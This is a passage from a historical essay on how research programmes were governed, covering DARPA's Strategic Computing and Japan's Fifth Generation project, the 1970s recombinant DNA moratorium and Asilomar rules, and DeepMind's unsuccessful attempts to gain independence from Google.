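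The project had largely met its hardware goals, but it had not produced a computer that could hold a conversation or translate freely. Faster inference was not enough, because people still had to write down the knowledge the machine would reason about, and nobody knew how to do that for everyday life. Ordinary workstations had also become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a special machine for logic. Fuchi remarked in 1992 that critics had once called the project reckless and now complained that it had failed to achieve such grand goals. Some of those goals had been MITI's own, but foreigners had exaggerated them, and the Americans who wanted a similar programme had the most reason to do so.

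### How Japan helped to sell an American programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the Pentagon that funds risky research. In 1981 it had 147 staff and a budget of $576 million. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought that microchips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence were all ready for rapid progress, and that universities lacked the money to exploit them. His new director, Robert Cooper, liked the idea and began promoting it.

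*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the main history of what followed. DARPA commissioned the book and then withdrew its support. One DARPA office director feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. The historians never gained full access to DARPA's files, but they interviewed most of the leading figures and found many documents in former employees' attics and garages.

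In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years and justified the sum by competition with Japan. The fear of Japanese competition had some basis, because Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum spread it further in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), written with Pamela McCorduck, and in testimony to Congress. He recommended DARPA, which had long funded him, as part of the response. In April 1983 a senior congressional aide told Cooper that $50 million for the first year was too little.

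Cooper and Kahn did not share the alarm. They had visited Japan and come home convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper thought the project's main purpose was to overcome Japan's language barrier with machine translation. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted to the historians, and said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. Unlike the refugee physicists of 1939, who sincerely feared a German bomb, Cooper used a rival he did not much fear because it gave Congress a reason to act that year. President Reagan signed the first appropriation in December 1983, and DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the programme over the following decade.

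### The argument over dates

Kahn did not want to tell Congress what the research would produce. He compared it to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose explorers could not have said in advance what they would find. Cooper answered that no legislator would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a "technology base" without knowing what it was for. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper's success to his willingness to name applications. Cooper also knew the research was uncertain, but he saw that he had to name applications to get a larger budget.

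While Kahn was in hospital in 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had recently joined DARPA, rewrite the plan around military uses. Kahn then reluctantly supplied the dates, after asking experts across the country how far their fields might get in five or ten years. He was embarrassed enough by the document to insist that it carry no author's name. The plan of October 1983 proposed one demonstration for each armed service:

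| Demonstration | Service | What the plan described |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Crosses 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, inspects a target and reports back |
| Pilot's associate | Air force | Monitors the aircraft and helps with navigation, tactics and mission planning |
| Battle management | Navy | Infers the enemy's forces, proposes strikes and simulates the results |

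All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Existing systems held about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA estimated that the vehicle alone would need 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second. To see, the vehicle would also need a computer 250 to 3,000 times faster than those of the day, small enough for it to carry and using less power than an electric kettle.

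New chips were supposed to make faster computers possible, those computers would run better AI, and the AI would drive the demonstrations. But the engineers had to start designing the vehicle before any of this existed. An earlier draft of the plan had acknowledged that success depended on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody can schedule.

### The vehicle that followed the road

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager responsible for the vehicle, asked experienced vision researchers what it could achieve and by when. He found their answers too cautious and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent". When the researchers objected strenuously, Kelly lowered the targets somewhat, but they still thought the targets too hard. This is good evidence of overclaiming, because DARPA's own experts had told it before any test that the dates were unrealistic.

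In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract. The company built an eight-wheeled fibreglass box, three metres high and weighing eight tons, and tested it near Denver. DARPA then added a demonstration six months before the first scheduled one, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. To meet the new date, Martin's engineers bought mostly standard equipment. The programme's own research could not have helped them in time. Some university teams did not receive their contracts until August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first public run.

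On that run, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a fairly straight paved road. A video camera sent pictures to an image processor, which looked for the edges of the road. The software used the edges to calculate points along the middle, plotted a path through them and steered towards it. If the vision system failed, the vehicle could drive without it for up to a quarter of the distance. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h, a slow walking pace, and used vision to steer for 870 of those metres. DARPA claimed that this was 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle.

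In the next test, in November, the vehicle had to drive at 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h round a sharp bend, and turn at a junction to repeat the course in the other direction. It could no longer drive without sensing its surroundings. It passed with the help of a laser scanner that measured distances, but it often behaved erratically.

Kelly and Martin's engineers had not expected following a road to be so hard. The system worked differently from day to day, depending on the light. It made errors when it encountered shadows, fresh asphalt, mud tracked onto the road by other vehicles, or pebbles glittering in the low autumn sun. The first road-following method, from the University of Maryland, worked in the laboratory, but outdoors the vehicle sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. A second method worked only on flat ground, and a third failed on curves.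 A fourth could handle hills and curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

The engineers therefore concentrated on whatever the next demonstration required. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. This left them little time to try out experimental software from the universities, although that had been one of the vehicle's main purposes. Chuck Thorpe, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worried that engineering and demonstrations were displacing the science. In 1985 he and his colleagues proposed their own laboratory in a converted Chevrolet van, which became known as Navlab. They offered to build two vans for less than $1.2 million.

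By 1987 Martin's vehicle could reach about 20 km/h on a road. In open country, where DARPA had planned for speeds of up to 60, it averaged about 3. That year a German team under Ernst Dickmanns drove a van at 96 km/h on an empty motorway, using modest computers that tracked only a few features of the road. This suggests that a less ambitious approach to vision could have made faster progress on roads. It does not show that DARPA's goal was within reach, because a motorway is much easier to drive on than rough ground.

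### Critics outside and inside

In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published an assessment of Strategic Computing for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that had begun as an electronic discussion about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Ornstein had earlier worked with Kahn on the proposal that won the contract to build DARPA's computer network, the ARPANET. The three argued that any computer may act wrongly in a situation its programmers did not foresee, that war produces many such situations, and that more speed and more rules would not remove this limit. They concluded that AI should not make decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic.

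Other members of the group asked how long a reconnaissance vehicle would stay unarmed, and how a robot tank would recognise women and children in its path. They most feared that such software would control nuclear weapons. Reagan had announced his missile defence programme, known as Star Wars, three weeks before DARPA first told Congress about Strategic Computing, and many people thought Strategic Computing was a cover for part of Star Wars.

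DARPA argued that existing supercomputers were built for scientific calculation and had little military use, whereas the armed forces needed machines that could reason about a battle. The plan's vehicle was a scout, and the other two systems would advise a pilot or an admiral, who would still make the decisions. Cooper also told the historians that he had never expected missile defence to work in his lifetime and had moved as much of that research as he could out of DARPA.

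But Cooper defended it badly in public. When senators asked whether a president would have time to approve an automatic response to a Soviet launch, he dismissed the question as hypothetical and lost his temper. Joseph Biden, then a senator, told him that he did not want missile defence "in the hands of a man like you". The criticism did not slow Strategic Computing and, according to Roland and Shiman, improved its standing in the Pentagon, where officers liked the idea of fighting robots. No machine from the programme made life-and-death decisions in battle in those years, so the question of who would answer for its mistakes remained theoretical.

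Two members of a Pentagon panel that reviewed the programme raised a more practical objection. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, and Robert Everett, who had worked on the computers of the American air defence system, doubted that AI was as ready as the plan claimed. Brooks wrote that the plan "overemphasizes the glamorous and speculative", and recommended investing in small, powerful microcomputers, which market competition was already improving. Their dissent appeared deep inside a favourable report in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the first funding.

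### The cuts after 1987

Cooper had always planned to stay at DARPA for exactly four years. He left in July 1985 and Kahn followed in September, before the programme had to deliver on its harder promises. That December Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set limits on the federal deficit and in effect ended Reagan's military build-up. DARPA's managers now had to defend the programme with less money and without the people who had won support for it.

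In 1987 DARPA drew up a plan for the second half of Strategic Computing and quietly lowered the goals for computer vision. It no longer promised a vehicle that could carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1993, and it dropped the million-processor machine meant to help with the vehicle's vision. That November Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took charge of the computing office. He doubted that AI was ready for large investments and cut its funding severely, while work on parallel computers continued. He compared good funding to surfing, where the skill is in waiting for the right wave. In the spring of 1988 DARPA stopped developing the land vehicle, then briefly kept it as a test platform.

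Schwartz had a precedent in George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, who had asked every applicant to name milestones and "mid-term exams" and had drastically cut speech research when it missed its benchmarks. Applicants could win money from sceptical officials by promising results by set dates, but the next sceptical official could easily use missed dates to justify taking the money away. It would have been harder to show that Kahn's vaguer proposal had failed, though Congress might never have funded it.

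Missed dates were only part of the reason for the cuts. The vehicle had passed its early tests, the deficit law put pressure on every defence programme's budget, and Schwartz would probably have disliked expert systems whatever their schedule. But the tests had pushed Martin's engineers towards a machine that could follow one road in Colorado, and by 1988 few people believed that more work of the same kind would produce one that could cross a battlefield.

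### Did the money pay off later?

Defenders of both programmes say they trained people and built technology that proved valuable only later. Their case is strongest for parallel computing. Kahn had hoped for a machine with 1,000 processors by 1987. Thinking Machines, a start-up that DARPA supported, exceeded this number with the Connection Machine, which had 65,536 very simple processors. In the early 1990s DARPA's managers continued this work under the name "high-performance computing" and replaced the goal of machine intelligence with a list of difficult scientific problems.

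In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a small neural network to steer the Navlab vehicle from examples of human driving. Former members of the Navlab project later worked on self-driving cars. Speech recognition improved enough for commercial use. DARPA officials claimed that DART, a program for planning military transport, saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to repay the agency's entire spending on AI, but they never published accounts that would let an outsider check this.

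The argument is weaker for the programmes' central idea. Frederick Hayes-Roth, an expert on these systems, wrote in 1993 that the existing generation had no hope of producing general, humanlike intelligence. The parallel chips that later made large neural networks practical came mainly from the video game market and owed little to inference machines. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the American history, judges the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

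The defence also leaves out what else the money could have funded. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA spent huge sums on AI, and wonders what would have happened if the programme had supported networks. Training is a real benefit, but any large research programme trains people. A defender who credits these two programmes with more than that would have to show that the same researchers would have achieved less on other projects, which is impossible to test.

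### Why the patrons kept control

Before the cuts, the researchers seemed to be in charge of DARPA's computing office, IPTO. Most of its managers came from the same few universities that it funded. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, a founder of the field, said that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves". The researchers also knew far more than the officials above them, which in Aghion and Tirole's model gives a subordinate real control.

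The researchers kept that control only while officials approved what they proposed. A new director could cut a budget without a technical argument, and the researchers had few other places to take their work. The largest alternative in the United States was a consortium of computer companies, which spent about $300 million over eight years, mostly on problems its members chose. The personal computer market was growing much faster, but its customers wanted spreadsheets and word processors. In Japan, the engineers worked for companies that had little use for logic machines, and most went back to their employers when MITI's support ended.

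## Recombinant DNA, 1971–1979: research paused by its own scientists

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s American biologists learned to make it and put it into living bacteria, which copied the added genes every time they divided. Some of them worried that they might create a new disease by accident. In July 1974, before anyone had come to harm, they called for a halt to the experiments they feared most, and in 1975 they agreed to resume under safety rules. Unlike the physicists who first proposed the atomic bomb, they kept a large say in what happened next, because the government agency that paid for most of the work adopted their rules.

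### Berg's experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a virus to carry foreign genes into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus whose DNA forms a small ring. In 1971 his team prepared to open the ring and insert genes that bacteria use to digest a sugar. Janet Mertz, a graduate student on the team, wondered whether the hybrid would also multiply inside *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that lives in the human gut.

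SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. If *E. coli* carrying its genes escaped from the laboratory, the bacteria might settle in people's intestines, spread from person to person and perhaps cause cancer. Nobody knew how likely this was. Millions of people had received early batches of polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 without any visible rise in cancer, but researchers had not yet followed them closely.

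That June, Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and decided that autumn to postpone putting the hybrid into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had never planned that step. In both accounts, he held back because of Pollack's objection. His team made the hybrid DNA in a test tube and published the method in 1972.

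Berg also organised a meeting on the dangers of tumour viruses in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Francis Black of Yale told the meeting that progress against cancer might be worth the loss of five or ten lives. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, was less willing to accept this, pointing out that the people who died might have no connection with the research or the fame it brought.

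### The call for a halt

By then the method had become much easier. In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at one sequence. Mertz and a colleague found that it leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it can join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to combine two plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and the combined plasmid made *E. coli* resistant to both.

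Boyer described the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual meeting in New Hampshire. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and published the request as a letter in *Science* that September. The Academy put Berg in charge of the study. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that he was shocked to learn that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up.

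Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Cohen was not invited, and when he heard that no plasmid expert had attended, he threatened to write his own letter. Berg asked him to sign the group's letter instead. Cohen and Boyer, the two men whose research the halt might hurt most, were both among its eleven signatories.

In the letter, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not naturally have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

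### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Roughly 90 were American and the rest came from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

The scientists disagreed sharply. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions proposed. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, asked whether anyone believed the work carried no risk. He urged his colleagues to design bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

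On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might sue the scientists after an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later that year, writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement. The next morning nearly everyone voted to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the statement as a whole. Cohen objected that he could not support a text without seeing its final wording. The following day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

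### How the rules worked

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each level to two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria and gene carriers (plasmids or viruses) that are unlikely to survive or spread if they get out.

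| Estimated risk | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, enclosed cabinets for work that makes spray | Safer strains as they become available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lower air pressure inside than outside | Strains much less able to multiply outside |
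| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested strains whose growth can be confined to the laboratory |

A scientist who joined DNA from two bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only minimal containment, because the combination was probably nothing new. Making a dangerous human germ resistant to a useful antibiotic required moderate or high containment, depending on how severe a disease it caused. Putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*, the step that had alarmed Pollack, required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria. The participants agreed to defer some experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins.

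The NIH issued guidelines on 23 June 1976 that replaced the Asilomar recommendations and, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, were stricter. They numbered the levels of physical containment P1 to P4 and the levels of biological containment EK1 to EK3, after K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK1 was ordinary K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Researchers also had to confirm the safety of an EK3 strain by feeding it to animals.

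A litre of dense culture can hold around a trillion bacteria. If a litre of EK2 culture escaped, about 10,000 bacteria would survive. This helps to explain why the rules also required physical barriers and why the Asilomar scientists were wary of large volumes. But a proven weak strain could make some of the physical precautions unnecessary, so scientists who wanted to avoid building expensive laboratories had a reason to develop one.

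### Why the pause held

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that the moratorium was "universally observed". Szilard and his colleagues had tried to keep chain-reaction research secret in 1939, but their attempt failed as soon as one French team published. The biologists in 1974 had several advantages over Szilard's group.

Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. A scientist who broke the pause would have had to hide the results and so could not have won credit for them. The NIH funded the great majority of American projects and could withdraw its money. Other governments also responded quickly. The French agency that reviewed research grants imposed a similar moratorium that summer, and Britain set up a working party.

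There was little commercial money in the field during the pause, whereas companies facing the calls to slow AI in 2026 had far more money at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the pause, but Boyer only co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the method, in 1976.

The pause also lasted only seven months and covered only two types of experiment, so most biologists could carry on with other work. Those affected knew that a meeting early in 1975 would reconsider it. Because all these conditions held at once, the case cannot show which mattered most. Berg adds that the scientists settled the matter before an organised opposition could form.

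### Who had a say

Critics of the conference argue that the scientists could reach agreement because they left so many people out. Berg approved the final guest list. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, suggested that the organisers could have invited environmental groups and specialists in workers' health, though he admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, complained that hardly anyone there had experience with dangerous germs and called the participants "innocents abroad". Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter demanding public participation. Participants received it but never formally discussed it.

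The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that they dealt with "the means, not the ends". Earlier in the decade, public debate had centred on whether people should alter human genes at all. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how attention moved to escaped germs and regulation after Asilomar. Berg replies that gene therapy and modified crops were still far off, while the hazards of the planned experiments needed an immediate answer. That is a reasonable defence for leaving out those subjects, but weapons were a more immediate concern.

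The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Many people thought the treaty had largely settled the question of biological weapons, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The Soviet Union had signed it, and a spokesman for the five Soviet scientists at Asilomar supported the consensus there. Yet in those years their government was secretly expanding its weapons programme, which came to include work on making germs resistant to antibiotics. Putting biological weapons on the Asilomar agenda would hardly have stopped this, because the pause relied on scientists' desire to publish and their dependence on open public funding, neither of which applied to a secret military laboratory.

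Members of the public first gained real power over the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University planned a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on the day the NIH released its guidelines. In July 1976 the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which was later extended. The city also appointed a review board of residents who were not specialists. Krimsky was a member, so he was not a neutral judge of how Asilomar had treated the public. After questioning scientists for months, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. The council made this law in February 1977, after a halt about as long as the scientists' own.

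None of the bills proposed in Congress in the 1970s became law, but Cambridge's ordinance did. The National Library of Medicine overlooks the ordinance when it states that none of the legal controls proposed that decade became law. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules in the Boston area helped the commercial biotechnology industry operate there. If so, the scientists who feared public involvement were wrong at least about that area.

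The governance lag was about three years, if measured from June 1973, when Boyer and Cohen's method became known, to July 1976, when the Cambridge council called for a halt to its use. From February 1975, the NIH could discipline its own grantees. But the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the 1976 guidelines bound only research with NIH support. Other federal agencies later adopted them for their own grants, while private companies could choose whether to comply unless a state or city required them to.

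### Were the scientists too cautious?

Defenders of the Asilomar rules point out that the participants had agreed to start with strict precautions and revise them as they learned more. In 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that E. coli K-12 posed no serious risk of turning into a dangerous gut germ. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978. By 2004, Berg writes, scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

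Some evidence of safety was already available in 1975. Anderson and a colleague told the conference that K-12 seldom passed its plasmids to other gut bacteria. Their results did not cover every organism or gene that scientists might want to use, so a temporary halt was still sensible for the rest. Fredrickson argues that the decision should not be judged by the later safety record, which nobody at Asilomar could have known. In March 1977, during the fight over legislation, Berg said that speaking out had been right at the time. Distillations reports that he did not know whether he would do it again.

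The scientists were less cautious about the benefits, and many predicted that useful drugs and better crops would come soon. Berg concedes that these took longer than expected and that some never appeared. The conference was more careful in its statement, admitting that the method had no practical application yet.

### The fiftieth anniversary

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to reconsider how to govern biotechnology. On the opening night, some 75 of them symbolically buried the 1975 conference in the sand, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. This time participants spent three months drafting 27 separate "entreaties" instead of a single statement, each with the support of at least a tenth of those present. One condemned biological weapons, and another dealt with organisms deliberately released into the environment.

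Opponents of the new Asilomar conference said that scientists were still regulating themselves. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that campaigners and academics questioned the meeting's democratic legitimacy in an open statement. Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports that one of the scientists from the 1975 meeting partly agreed. He said that researchers should not be the only ones to decide, and that cheap, widely available tools made it hard to imagine such a meeting succeeding again.

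AI researchers had met at the site in 2017 to discuss principles for their own field. The 2025 meeting was about AI's use in biology. Participants discussed Evo 2, a model that predicts and generates DNA sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Rice University reports that within a month of Evo 2's publication, a user had put the virus data back and posted the altered model online.

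The entreaty on AI proposes sorting biological models into access levels by risk, as the 1975 rules sorted experiments. It also proposes screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, including new ones that an AI has designed. It accepts that access levels would not be enough on their own. A copied model keeps working anywhere, unlike the bacteria that the 1975 scientists could use, which would die outside the laboratory.

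## DeepMind and Google, 2010–2026

DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and it now builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI features in its search engine. The founders feared what artificial general intelligence might do if careless people controlled it, so they sold only after Google accepted two conditions. They then spent years seeking a legal structure that Google could not override. Google ended the talks in 2021, and in August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory.

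The fullest account of those talks is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), part of which appeared in Colossus magazine. Mallaby had unusual access to Hassabis, with more than thirty hours of conversations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. He also interviewed other people, but his account of private meetings and the motives of Google's executives leans towards Hassabis's side.

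### Thiel, Musk and the first £1.4 million

Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had once been the world's second-best under-14 chess player. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. In 2010 few investors cared about AI, which had disappointed its backers for half a century. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who wrote about the dangers of AI, introduced Hassabis to the technology investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis prepared for a year and used chess to start the conversation. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time).

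Elon Musk invested in DeepMind about two years later. Over lunch at his rocket company, SpaceX, Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that it would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not considered this, and he invested so that he could follow the technology closely.

According to Metz and colleagues, the founders believed that understanding the risks of AI made them uniquely suited to protect the world from those risks. According to Mallaby, Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers in one secluded place, and he and his colleagues sometimes compared this idea to the Manhattan Project. A single careful team would have had no rival to race against, but it would also have made decisions for everyone else, which would have been overreach even if the team had been as careful as Hassabis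 intended.

Overclaiming is harder to establish. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Mallaby's book, quotes a description of Hassabis's goal as a machine with a place in the cosmos "once ascribed to an all-powerful divinity". Nothing DeepMind had built in 2010 supported an ambition on that scale. But Thiel was making a small investment in a long shot, and the laboratory soon had results. It built a system that learned to play Atari games, and in 2016 its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players, about ten years sooner than most researchers had expected. Hassabis had not yet built AGI when he spoke at Stanford's business school in June 2026, but by his own assessment the broad arcs of the original plan had gone "unbelievably well" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

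### The sale and its two conditions

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his students auctioned themselves to the technology companies. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. At that price for three researchers, a start-up could not expect to keep its staff for long. By then, Mallaby adds, Thiel had declined to invest more and Hassabis was tired of raising money.

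Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. The founders required that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI work. Google accepted these conditions and paid $650 million. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money but refused the conditions.

DeepMind had other reasons for choosing Google besides the conditions. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis thought Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but it was doubtful that he could raise enough money, whereas Google could clearly supply the compute.

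The founders had the most bargaining power before they signed, while two rich companies were competing for them. Afterwards Google owned the whole company, and it was largely up to Google whether the two conditions were enforced. The companies never published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what remedy, if any, the founders had if Google broke it.

### The safety board meets once

The oversight board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Suleyman had pressed for it harder than the other founders. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended. A few weeks earlier, Musk had quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, at a birthday party. Page looked forward to people merging with intelligent machines and called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans.

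The board never met again. Within months Musk had helped to found OpenAI as a rival laboratory, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis was furious, and Mallaby presents Musk and Hoffman as guests who listened to DeepMind's plans, supposedly in good faith, and then used them against it. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed more than 80 people, give more weight to Musk's belief that Page was dangerously wrong about AI and to his anger at losing DeepMind, an explanation compatible with Mallaby's.

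Either way, the founders had chosen overseers who had reasons to compete with the project. An investor rich enough to stand up to Google could also start another laboratory. The board had no budget or shares of its own, so when it stopped meeting, nobody outside Google could revive it.

### Project Mario

Google reorganised itself in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, which also owned several smaller businesses. This made it easier to imagine DeepMind as a separate company. DeepMind's founders tried to make it one, in an effort code-named Project Mario.

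They proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority required five votes, so if each company's members voted as a bloc, the company that persuaded two of the independents would prevail. Whoever chose the independents would therefore have had a great deal of influence over DeepMind's future.

In 2016 the negotiations reached a term sheet, a short and usually non-binding outline of a deal that precedes the contract. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected to the separation. In Mallaby's book he seems less convinced than Hassabis of how far AI would go, but he had reason to object even if he didn't believe in AGI. Google already relied on AI in search, advertising and translation, and an independent DeepMind could have refused to work on any of them.

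The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, including $1 billion from Hoffman, even though he had backed OpenAI after attending the SpaceX meeting. The money would have paid for research, but it would not have given the founders any right to leave, because Google still owned the company.

The founders called the organisation they wanted a "global interest company", which would serve the world's interests while keeping a commercial relationship with Google. Neither British nor American law has a legal form of that name, so the company's protections would have depended entirely on what the founders and Alphabet wrote into its constitution. A public benefit corporation would have been a more familiar choice, but shareholders elect its board, and DeepMind had only one shareholder.

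The talks were still going on in January 2017. That month Hassabis joined Musk and other prominent figures in AI at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks to humanity, had organised the meeting. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of those voting. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. Hassabis and Musk both endorsed the list. The NIH had made the biologists' rules a condition of its funding, but no funder of AI did the same with these principles, and the companies that paid for the research were also the ones competing.

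Google ended the negotiations in the spring of 2021. DeepMind told its staff in April, as Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to a summary of her article on thevergetoday, the founders had at one point suggested nonprofit status for DeepMind.

### Why the founders could not leave

Google owned almost everything the founders would have needed to leave. It held the staff's employment contracts and the intellectual property, so researchers who resigned could take their skills but not their code, models or unpublished results. It also owned the data centres where DeepMind trained its large systems, partly on chips that Google had designed and did not sell. An independent DeepMind would have had to rent machines from Google or one of its competitors.

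A threat of mass resignation might still have worked. OpenAI's employees could make that threat in 2023 because another rich company was ready to hire them all. But DeepMind's researchers had no such offer. If they had left, Hassabis would have had to start again, while Google kept AlphaGo and everything built on it.

Google also had more to lose each year by granting DeepMind independence. In 2014 it paid $650 million for a laboratory whose best-known system played Atari games. Each later success made DeepMind more valuable to Google and strengthened the founders' argument that their work needed special oversight, and they asked for more independence every year.

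Google had a reasonable case too. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to its British accounts, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted about eight years. It would probably have run out sooner, since most of DeepMind's income came from other Alphabet companies and the cost of training leading models rose steeply. The nine-member board would not have been democratic, either. The founders were proposing to hand a technology they considered historic to a few people they would help select, whereas Alphabet answers, however imperfectly, to shareholders and regulators.

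Because DeepMind's researchers understood the science far better than Alphabet's directors did, they had considerable freedom to choose what they studied, but they could not decide who owned the results. Google let them spend years on problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Their position resembled that of DARPA's AI researchers before the cuts of 1987.

### Patient records at the Royal Free

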